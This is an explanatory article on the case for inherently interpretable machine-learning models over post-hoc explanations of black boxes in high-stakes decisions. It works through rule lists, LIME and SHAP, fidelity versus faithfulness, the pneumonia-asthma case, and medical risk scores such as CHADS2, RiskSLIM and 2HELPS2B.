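# The case for inherently interpretable models over post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions

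## What is the difference between an interpretable model and an explained black box?

An inherently interpretable model is a machine-learning model restricted in form so that people can follow how it computes each prediction. The common alternative is to build a black box, a model that nobody can follow, and then use a separate procedure to produce an account of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. The choice matters most for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant bail or how to treat a patient, which can seriously affect a person's health, liberty or livelihood. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that these decisions call for interpretable models and that explaining a black box is no substitute.

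### One defendant, two models

In 2013 and 2014, Broward County in Florida scored people awaiting trial for their risk of reoffending. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) uses 6,907 of the resulting records. Each row is a person, and each column is a feature, such as age, sex or number of prior offences. Another column records the outcome, which is whether the person had a new criminal charge within two years; 46% did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls data like these tabular, a term it reserves for data whose features are also meaningful on their own, as a person's age is but a single pixel in a photograph is not.

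Training is the search for a model that predicts the outcome column from the others. Angelino and colleagues wrote a program, CORELS, that searches among rule lists: ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. The search penalises every extra rule. Rudin prints one result, with "arrest" as the name of the outcome:

```
IF       age is 18-20 and sex is male           -> predict arrest
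ELSE IF  age is 21-23 and priors are 2 or 3     -> predict arrest
ELSE IF  priors are more than 3                 -> predict arrest
ELSE                                            -> predict no arrest
```

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences, for example, is too old for the first rule. He meets both conditions of the second, so the model predicts arrest without using the rule about more than three priors. Those steps are the entire calculation, so anyone can see that his sex made no difference and that the prediction would have changed if he had been 24 or had only one prior offence, because the last line would then have applied.

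Oddly, the list also predicts "no arrest" for a 20-year-old woman with two priors but "arrest" for the same woman two years later with the same record. A defence lawyer can find that in a minute and argue about it. A readable model can still be wrong, and Rudin and colleagues say explicitly that an interpretable model lets people decide whether or not to trust it. Angelino and colleagues describe their models as predictive only, with no claim about the causes of crime.

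Suppose the court uses another model that takes in the same man's record and also returns "arrest", but does so by combining a thousand large decision trees or passing his data through a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Rudin calls a model a black box if its formula is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps the formula secret, as with COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the Broward County scores. How opaque a model is also depends on who is looking. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes between computations that even developers cannot follow, models whose scientific basis domain experts cannot see, and models that make no everyday sense to lay users.

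When the man's lawyer asks for reasons, somebody runs a second program on the black box, which gives mainly his age and his two prior offences. The prediction is the same as the rule list's, and the reasons look similar. But the rule list's reasons are the calculation itself, while the black box's come from another program, so somebody has to establish separately that they describe what the model did.

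### Models that people can read

Rule lists, like decision trees, are logical models. At each branch of a tree, a condition determines which way the case goes, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. Every rule list is a one-sided tree, and any tree can be turned into a list by writing out each path to a leaf. With either model, the user gets a prediction and the conditions that produced it.

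A scoring system adds a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Rudin reproduces a five-line system that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or older. If our 22-year-old's two offences both led to arrests and no other line applies, he scores 2, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest.

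Generalized additive models, or GAMs, replace the points with curves. The model is a sum,

score = f₁(age) + f₂(priors) + f₃(…) + …

and each f is a curve that the user can see on a chart of its own. To check a prediction, one reads the height of the age curve at 22 and the height of the priors curve at 2, does the same for any other features, and adds. Rudin and colleagues recommend GAMs for continuous measurements, and for large sets of medical records in particular.

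Case-based models compare a new case with stored examples and output a prediction along with the examples that matched. Rudin describes an image classifier of this kind, called a prototype network, that scores a photograph by its similarity to learned parts of training images. It identifies a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, by matching its head, throat and feathers to those of sparrows it was trained on.

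### Procedures that explain a black box

A surrogate model is a simple model that somebody fits to imitate the outputs of a black box. The best-known procedure for fitting one around a single case is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME makes up many variants of the case: a text with some words missing, a photograph with some patches greyed out, or here a record with a different age or number of priors. It runs the black box f on every variant z, and then looks for a linear model g, with only a handful of features, that minimises

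Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the weight π(z) shrinks as the variant gets less like the original. What comes out is a short list of features with weights, some pushing towards the prediction and some against. It holds only near the case in question. Other surrogates try to imitate the black box everywhere. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare approximations of this sort to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering and misleading to anyone who doesn't know where it breaks down.

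*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature one number. These numbers add up to the difference between the model's prediction for a case and its average prediction. Suppose a black box predicts an average risk of 0.45 and a risk of 0.70 for one man, based on his age and priors. Given only his age, its expected prediction is 0.55, so age adds 0.10 and priors add the remaining 0.15. If priors are considered first, the expected prediction is 0.65, so priors add 0.20 and age adds 0.05. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving 0.075 for age and 0.175 for priors, which add up to the difference of 0.25. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so in practice software estimates the average.

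Lundberg and Lee group LIME and SHAP as feature attribution methods because both give each feature one weight. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution, more than any other class. Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". They meant their method for models too complex to serve as their own explanation.

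Saliency maps are a similar kind of post-hoc explanation for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) calculates how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's score for a given class, then plots the values as a heat map over the picture. The map shows where the score is sensitive, but not how the network uses those pixels. Rudin and colleagues compare it to an estate agent who says only that the price of a house came from the roof and the backyard.

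A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who is turned down with an income of £30,000 and told that £45,000 would have been enough. A program finds counterfactuals by searching for small changes to the input that flip the output. There can be several, and the smallest change isn't always the most useful, because it may be one the person can't make. A 22-year-old defendant, for example, can't change their age. Wachter and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method reveals nothing about the model's internal logic, because a person can act on a counterfactual without understanding the algorithm.

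### Fidelity and faithfulness

The usual test of a surrogate is fidelity, which is how often its predictions match those of the black box. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines it as one minus the expected disagreement between the two over the data. Faithfulness is a stronger property, which requires an explanation to describe the calculation that the model performs. A surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose there are four defendants. The black box predicts arrest for anyone who lives in the north of the city, while the surrogate predicts arrest for anyone with two or more prior offences.

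| Person | Priors | District | Black box (uses district) | Surrogate (uses priors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | South | no arrest | no arrest |
| B | 1 | South | no arrest | no arrest |
| C | 2 | North | arrest | arrest |
| D | 4 | North | arrest | arrest |

In this data the two features always coincide, so the surrogate matches every output of the black box and its fidelity is 100%. But it misleads C, who will think his record counted against him when it was his address. If he moves south, the black box will switch to "no arrest" and the surrogate will not. Checking the surrogate against the existing data cannot reveal this mistake. Finding it requires testing the black box on cases where the two features don't coincide, or looking inside it.

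Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a black box perfectly without using the same features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the black box outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The explanation's fidelity is exactly 1, although it never uses the feature that the model uses. Fidelity can be nearly as high when the correlation is weaker. Using records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail, they built a classifier that relied on race and gender, then a set of rules to explain it that contained neither. The rules agreed with the classifier on 98.2% of the cases held back for testing. Rudin describes the reverse error, in which a surrogate that uses race can closely imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history, because race correlates with both.

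Researchers use these two words loosely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, finds that papers use both for the same idea and define it with many different formulas. Rudin's claim that explanations cannot have perfect fidelity does not contradict the proof above, because Rudin means a complete match to what the model computes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), on using one language model as a stand-in for another, measures the levels separately: whether the two models make similar predictions, whether the same inputs drive those predictions, and whether the internal mechanisms are alike. It treats agreement on predictions without agreement on the inputs behind them as a critical failure.

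### What counts as interpretable

There is no single definition, and Rudin thinks there cannot be one. On this view interpretability is a set of constraints on a model's form, and the right constraints depend on the domain. Rudin and colleagues write the general recipe as an optimisation problem: choose the model f that minimises

average error of f + C × interpretability penalty of f

subject to whatever hard constraints the domain imposes. The number C sets how much error one would accept for a more readable model. In CORELS the penalty is the number of rules. That suits tabular data, where people can check a short list of meaningful features and, by the estimate Rudin cites, can hold only about seven items in mind at once. It would be useless for photographs, since a classifier that looked at five pixels would be no easier to understand. Elsewhere the constraint might be a direction. A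 requirement that predicted risk never rise with age, other things being equal, would have ruled out the odd treatment of the 20-year-old woman.

Interpretability comes in degrees, and a model of a familiar type isn't necessarily interpretable. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can understand a linear model with hundreds of significant features, even though every weight is open to inspection, and that machine-learning practitioners can interpret some models that laypeople can't. Rudin and colleagues don't see the lack of a single measure of interpretability as a problem, because predictive performance has no single measure either. That seems fair, but unless somebody sets the constraints for a domain beforehand, a disagreement about whether an interpretable model can do the job may turn into one about what counts as interpretable.

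The terminology is also inconsistent. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the terms interchangeably, as did 7 of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Authors who distinguish the terms do so in different ways. Mittelstadt and colleagues define interpretability as how well a human can comprehend a model or a decision, and count post-hoc methods as one way of providing it. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) say that explainable AI shows why a model made a choice and interpretable AI shows how. Formal definitions are rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, and only 11% formally defined what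 the explanations were meant to achieve.

The sections below keep to Rudin's usage. "Interpretable" describes a model designed with constraints that let people follow it, and "explanation" means a post-hoc explanation unless qualified. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, made the same distinction in 2026. Under this usage, mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, is a post-hoc method despite its name.

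## What did the argument of 2018 and 2019 claim, and what was it answering?

Rudin first made the argument in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop on correcting trends in machine learning that went online in November 2018. In May 2019, Rudin published an expanded version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, dropping "Please" from the title and adding "Use Interpretable Models Instead". Rudin was arguing against the belief that models people can understand are usually less accurate, so that anyone who wants both accuracy and reasons needs a black box with an explanation attached. According to Rudin, every recent review of the field took this belief for granted.

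### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of a readable model exposing a dangerous pattern predates the dispute. In the mid-1990s, a group of institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks performed best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

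The project also tried a program that learns rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was in the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the pattern to decide admissions would have meant sending asthmatics home because earlier asthmatics had survived in intensive care.

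The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew ways to fix that, such as removing the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe. The researchers therefore used logistic regression despite its lower AUC.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted GAMs to it. They also fitted GA2Ms, which add terms for selected pairs of features. The user can view each of these terms as a heat map. They compared both kinds of model with logistic regression and with random forests and LogitBoost, which each combine many small models. In a second, larger task, they predicted which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

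| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models perform slightly better than the others on pneumonia. The table doesn't include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the AAAS abstract of a later talk by Caruana, says the new model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

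The asthma pattern appeared again, this time on a chart where a doctor could see it and either delete the term or redraw its curve. Other charts showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk of death, patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier or more aggressive care.

Testing on held-out patients could not have caught the error, because hospitals had treated those patients in the same way, and a model that predicts lower risk for asthma patients scores better on them. The case is therefore strong evidence for looking inside a model before using it, but weaker evidence against post-hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP did not exist in the 1990s, but a feature attribution for the neural network might well have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk.

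### A trade-off drawn without data

Lipton (2016) used the asthma case in a more sceptical paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when the score a model is trained to improve leaves out something they care about, but that researchers had not agreed on what the word meant. The paper separated post-hoc explanation from transparency and gave three tests for transparency: whether a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each part had a meaning, and whether the training procedure was well understood. A compact neural network could be more transparent by these tests than an unwieldy rule list. The same concern applies to the readmission model above, which has over 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues could print only the top six for each of three patients.

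Lipton warned that explanations designed to satisfy people can be plausible but misleading, as when a college attributes discriminatory admissions decisions to "leadership". Rudin makes much the same complaint. But Lipton also warned that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust might hinder improvements in health care, and said post-hoc methods have the advantage of not sacrificing predictive performance. Both remarks assume that requiring transparency can make predictions less accurate.

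DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a programme around that assumption. Its call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserts "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The next day the programme's manager, Gunning, showed prospective applicants a graph of this tension. His slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), plot families of methods by prediction accuracy and explainability, with no numbers on either axis.

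Rudin reprinted the graph as an example of "blind belief in the myth", and objected that no experiment had produced it and that it wasn't clear what experiment could. A fair comparison would hardly set a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 against a neural network from 2018. But DARPA had never presented the graph as data. The slides carry the label "Explainability (notional)", and Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), call it a notional graph. Rudin's criticism applies better to the call, which states the tension as a fact and gives no evidence for it. By 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension.

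Interpretable models were one of the programme's three strategies, alongside modified deep learning and surrogate models such as LIME's. The call even names rule lists that Rudin had helped to develop as a promising direction. But DARPA described such models as more explainable "even if their performance is less than optimal", which was the premise Rudin disputed.

### Five charges and three obstacles

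The journal article makes five charges against explained black boxes.

1. Black boxes are usually unnecessary, because accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict. On tabular data, Rudin finds little difference between complex and simple methods once analysts have prepared the data properly. A readable model also helps them to prepare it. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.
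2. Explanations are not faithful to what the black box computes. If one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, users can't rely on the other nine either.
3. Even a correct explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense. Saliency maps are Rudin's example. Researchers also tend to show maps only for pictures that the network classified correctly, which gives a false sense of confidence.
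4. People cannot easily combine a black box's output with facts that are not in the database.
5. A black box with an explanation on top makes for a complicated procedure in which people make mistakes. COMPAS can need more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in them have affected bail and parole decisions. The 2018 version mentions this only as a side note.

Only the second and third charges are about explanations. The others would apply to a black box that came with no explanation at all.

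Rudin then gives three reasons why people would still prefer black boxes. One is financial. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its business if customers could use a short public rule list instead, and the people harmed by a bad prediction are not the ones who profit from the model. Rudin thinks only policy can solve this, and proposes two legal mandates. Another reason is that interpretable models take more effort to build. They need domain experts, the optimisation problems are hard to compute, and many organisations have nobody trained to do the work. Rudin replies that the extra analyst and computer time is worth paying for when the stakes are high.

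The last obstacle is the belief that black boxes find patterns that simpler models would miss. Rudin answers that a transparent model might find the same patterns and show them to the user. The pneumonia study supports this for one dataset, since the rule learner, logistic regression and the GA2M all found the asthma effect.

The claim covers only high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, which Rudin takes to be the main reasons for wanting an interpretable or explained model. Analysts may still use a black box during development, for example to see what accuracy is achievable. Rudin also allows that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, and says only that none has turned up in the many applications Rudin has worked on.

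### Facts outside the database

Suppose a judge is considering the 22-year-old whose score of 2 on Rudin's five-line scoring system corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest. The police report describes an offence much worse than the formal charge. The five lines cover only age and prior arrests, so the judge can see that the score leaves out the current offence. If the judge thinks the offence deserves as much weight as one of the existing lines, adding a third point would raise the risk to 88.1%.

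COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current offence either, so the judge has to consider it separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes seriousness will leave it out. If another secret model did include it, a judge who didn't know that might count it twice.

That part of the charge is about secrecy. In an appendix, Rudin concedes that when a black box is complicated but public, people at least know which variables it uses. The rest of the problem, deciding how far to adjust the estimate, is hard with any model. Nothing in the scoring system shows that a brutal offence makes a future arrest more likely, let alone that it is worth exactly one point. With a readable model, a judge could still guess badly, but would have a scale on which to place the guess and could see which recorded features might already stand in for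 the missing fact.

The charge is stronger in the pneumonia case, where the outside fact was that hospitals had treated asthmatics differently. Doctors knew this, but the database didn't record it as a reason for survival. The GA2M had a specific term that the doctors could correct.

### The argument as premises

The argument's conclusion is that people should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models rather than black boxes explained after the fact. The full argument has six premises, one of which is a value judgement about which trade-offs are worth making.

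| Premise | Kind | What survives if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| For most high-stakes problems, somebody can build an interpretable model about as accurate as the best black box | Empirical | A case for weighing accuracy against the ability to check, problem by problem |
| An explanation simple enough to read must differ somewhere from a model that is not | Logical | The whole conclusion, because an explanation that matched completely could replace the black box |
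| Those differences mislead people in practice, and users can't tell when | Empirical | The claim that black boxes are unnecessary, but not that explaining them is dangerous |
| People who can follow a calculation are better at catching its errors and adding outside facts | Empirical | The benefit to developers and auditors, but not to the judge or doctor using the model |
| Being able to check a high-stakes decision is worth the extra cost of building the model | Value | A preference for interpretable models where they cost no more to build |
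| Companies profit from black boxes and don't bear the cost of their errors | Incentives | The conclusion, but with less need for a law to enforce it |

The argument depends mostly on the premise that an interpretable model can predict as well as a black box. If it can, the black box has little to offer, even if explanations of it are good. If the interpretable model predicts worse, the criticisms of explanations still hold, but they are only reasons not to rely on explanations. A hospital could accept all of them and still use the black box without explanations after a clinical trial.

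Even then the conclusion might hold in some cases. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s chose the model they could read, although its AUC was 0.09 lower than the neural network's on one of their datasets, because the network's unknown errors might have killed people. Defending that choice requires saying how much accuracy one would give up to be able to check the model. Rudin mostly avoids the question by denying that there is a gap in accuracy.

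The logical premise, that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, is hard to dispute. Only evidence about actual explanations, though, can show how often they are wrong and whether the errors fall on cases that matter. The incentives premise explains why a company might keep selling a black box after somebody has published an equally accurate rule list, but it has no bearing on which kind of model is better.

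### The restatement of 2021

In a 2021 survey of interpretable machine learning, Rudin and colleagues restated the position as five principles. The last is that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models "if possible", a qualification that the title of the 2019 article lacks. The survey also goes further on accuracy. In 2018 Rudin had denied that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability was necessary. The survey states that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off, and that interpretability often improves accuracy because it helps people find faults in their data.

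Rudin and colleagues also concede in the survey that there is "almost always" a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, meaning how few features or rules a model uses, particularly for extremely small models. Both statements can be true if a model can grow large enough to be accurate while staying small enough to read. So whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability depends partly on how large a model they call interpretable.

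They reduce the case against explained black boxes to three reasons: explanations mislead, black boxes are generally unnecessary, and explanations hide how hard complex models are to use. Someone typing in 130 values, for example, will make more mistakes than someone typing in five. They don't list the charge about outside facts. Elsewhere in the survey, they make the related point that black boxes turn computer-aided medical decisions into automated ones because physicians can't follow the reasoning.

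The survey also lists cases where interpretability is probably not needed: advertising, cases where the model is completely reliable and the reason would be trivial (there is no lesion in this mammogram), and tasks where a person can check or correct the output, such as outlining the chambers of the heart. Self-driving cars are different, however reliable they become, because after a crash somebody will need to know the reason. The heart example suggests that high stakes alone don't make interpretability necessary. A cardiologist can compare the outline with the scan without knowing how the model drew it, but a judge deciding on bail can't check a prediction about the next two years.

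## Why does medicine already rely on simple point scores?

Doctors have used interpretable models for decades, mostly scoring systems. Rudin notes that they have developed hundreds of these, and challenges machine learning researchers to produce scores that look as if a person wrote them but predict as well as any other model.

### Scores built by hand

CHADS2 estimates the yearly risk of stroke for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, reproduce the whole model:

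| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 2 |

The risk rises from 1.9% for a score of 0 to 18.2% for a score of 6. A 78-year-old with diabetes scores 2, a risk of 4.0%. If she has also had a stroke, she scores 4 and the risk is 8.5%. A panel of experts chose the facts and the points. Doctors use the total to help decide who should take drugs that prevent blood clots.

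Intensive-care units use longer scores to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) traces these back to APACHE in the early 1980s. Developers combined medical judgement with basic statistics. They generally picked the variables with significance tests and often weighted them with logistic regression, but they still had to decide where to put the cut-offs and how to turn the weights into whole numbers. SAPS II has 17 variables and APACHE IV has 142. Staff use these scores to judge how ill a patient is and where to direct resources.

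According to Ustun and Rudin, decision-makers like risk scores because they can do the arithmetic without a computer and see how much each fact changes the result. That also lets them override a prediction for a stated reason.

### What rounding does to a model

The usual shortcut for building a score is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Suppose four risk factors have weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and every patient starts at −1. A patient with the last factor and one of the others has a total of 0.7, which corresponds to an estimated risk of 67%. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes the first three weights to 0 and the last to 1, which lowers the same patient's estimated risk to 50%.

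To avoid losing factors in this way, analysts often scale up all the weights before rounding, so that the largest becomes, say, 5. The rounded weights are now 2, 2, 2 and 5, and the starting value is −4. The patient's total is 3, which gives a risk of 95%. Every weight grew by roughly the same factor, so the order of the patients has hardly changed, but the probabilities have moved towards 0 and 100%.

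A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens, so that about 30 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% have the event. AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on how the model ranks people. Ustun and Rudin compared ways of building scores on six public datasets, allowing at most five features and whole-number points from −5 to 5. These are their results for predicting arrest after release from prison, using records of 22,530 people. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

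| Method | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Round each weight | 0.555 | 7.3% |
| Rescale, then round | 0.692 | 24.2% |
| Replace every weight with +1 or −1 | 0.698 | 21.8% |
| RiskSLIM | 0.699 | 2.4% |

RiskSLIM is their own method. Its AUC is barely higher than that of the cruder scores in the middle rows, but the risks those scores predict are off by more than 20 percentage points on average. A judge or doctor who acted on those predictions would be badly misled.

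The comparison is a little unfair to traditional practice because, as Ustun and Rudin acknowledge, it leaves out the judgement of the experts who normally pick features and choose how to scale the weights. Rounding can also work much better than it did in this comparison, given enough computing. When they fitted 1,100 regressions, rounded each one, adjusted the points to improve the fit and kept the best result, that model equalled RiskSLIM's AUC on two of the six datasets.

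### Searching for the best whole numbers

RiskSLIM avoids rounding by requiring whole numbers from the start. In the version Rudin describes, it chooses points b₁, …, bₚ from the integers between −10 and 10 so as to minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ × (number of non-zero points)

where sᵢ = b₀ + b₁xᵢ₁ + … + bₚxᵢₚ is person i's total. The starting value b₀ is also a whole number, but it carries no penalty. The outcome yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't.

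The first term is the logistic loss, which ordinary logistic regression also minimises. It is largest for confident mistakes. If a patient has a seizure, a predicted risk of 88% adds 0.13 to the sum and a predicted risk of 5% adds 3.0. Because the loss depends on the probabilities themselves and not just on how they rank patients, minimising it tends to produce good calibration. The number λ sets how much extra loss one would accept to remove a feature from the score.

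Trying every combination of points is impractical because ten features alone allow 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, so Ustun and Rudin use cutting planes. Plotted against the points, the average loss forms a smooth bowl. At any position on the bowl, the program can calculate the height and slope, which define a flat plane that touches the bowl there and never rises above it. Several of these planes together approximate the bowl from below. The program finds the whole-number position where this approximation plus the penalty is lowest, calculates the true loss and slope there, and adds the plane they define. Because the approximation is never higher than the bowl, no model can have a lower total of loss and penalty than this minimum. When the best model found so far has a total equal to the minimum, the program has proved that no better model exists.

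In this simple form the method can stall, because each new plane makes the lowest whole-number position harder to find. On an artificial dataset with 20 features, it got stuck after 85 planes and still had only a poor model after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's version divides the possible points into regions and solves an easier problem in each that allows fractions. If the answer is in whole numbers, the program adds a plane; otherwise it splits the region again. It discards any region whose floor is above the best model so far. On the same dataset, this version found a good model in 9 minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

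Physicians attempt much the same search by hand. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before RiskSLIM helped finish the job.

### From points to a probability

Critically ill patients can have seizures that nobody can see, so hospitals monitor some of them continuously with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, wanted a score like CHADS2 for these patients. They had 5,427 recordings from three US institutions, and about one in eight patients had a seizure during monitoring. They limited RiskSLIM to six variables, and the result was 2HELPS2B:

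| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta activity or bilateral independent periodic discharges | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| Any earlier seizure | 1 |

Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and the EEG shows lateralised periodic discharges about once a second and nothing else on the list. The score is 2. The published risks follow the formula

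risk = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − score))

so the calculation is 1 / (1 + 2.72), or 27%. If brief rhythmic discharges then appear, the score rises to 4 and the risk to 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by 2.72.

2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.819. A penalised logistic regression held to the same limits had an AUC of 0.821 but a calibration error of 8.9%, compared with 2.7% for 2HELPS2B. Without the limits, a regression with 21 variables and unrounded weights had an AUC of 0.837. Simplicity therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.02 here, a small loss.

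The doctors later asked for a score that was even easier to use, with at most four variables and several restrictions on how those variables could combine. Ustun and Rudin found one that met every condition and had an AUC of 0.801, while the best of the rounding methods reached only about 0.75. Without RiskSLIM, the doctors would probably have concluded that their conditions were too strict. Because RiskSLIM also proved that its model fitted the data best under those conditions, the doctors could see how much performance they lost by imposing them and decide whether to relax any.

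### New hospitals

A score has to work on patients its developers never saw. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (2020), Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested 2HELPS2B on 2,111 other patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0%.

| Score | Predicted risk | Observed, original patients | Observed, new patients |
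|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |

The match is close except at a score of 2, where the true risk was 34% in both groups. RiskSLIM cannot correct this on its own because it puts whole-number points straight into the formula, which limits the possible risks to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and so on. This is why the same figures appear on Rudin's five-line arrest score. *FasterRisk* (2022) allows other values by dividing the total by a number that the program also chooses. In the rounding example above, dividing the total of 3 by 3.85 gives a risk of 69%, close to the original 67%. *FasterRisk* reports better results than every method it was compared with, by a large margin on datasets with highly correlated features, and attributes this to the wider choice of models.

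The validation study also used the score to decide how long to monitor patients. Patients who scored 0 in the first hour of EEG had about a 3% risk of a seizure in the next three days, so an hour of monitoring was enough. The study recommends 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 for anything higher. But some of the score's developers took part in the study. It also relied on existing records, so it can't show whether patients do better when hospitals follow the recommendations.

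Other scores have performed poorly on new groups of patients. *Acute seizure risk in patients with encephalitis* used logistic regression to build a point score called SEIZURE for people with inflammation of the brain, with an accuracy of 69% in internal tests. When *International evaluation of the SEIZUre Risk in Encephalitis (SEIZURE) score* tested it on European patients, the basic version had an AUC of only 0.62 and a more advanced version had an AUC of 0.67.

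The score probably performs poorly because it relies on information available at admission, such as the patient's level of consciousness, and not on EEG patterns. The way its developers chose the points is a less likely reason. In *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, clinical facts alone gave an AUC of 0.65 and EEG findings alone gave 0.82. Combining everything gave 0.84, compared with 0.81 for 2HELPS2B. The choice of measurements affected the AUC far more than the complexity of the formula did.

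### Machine-made scores in intensive care

Zhu and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons. Their program, GroupFasterRisk, extends *FasterRisk* by letting users cap the number of variables and require that risk only rise, or only fall, as a given measurement increases. They trained it on 30,238 patients in a public database, MIMIC III, and tested the resulting scores on patients from other hospitals in a second database, eICU.

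| Model | Variables | AUC, MIMIC III | AUC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not calculable | 0.873 |

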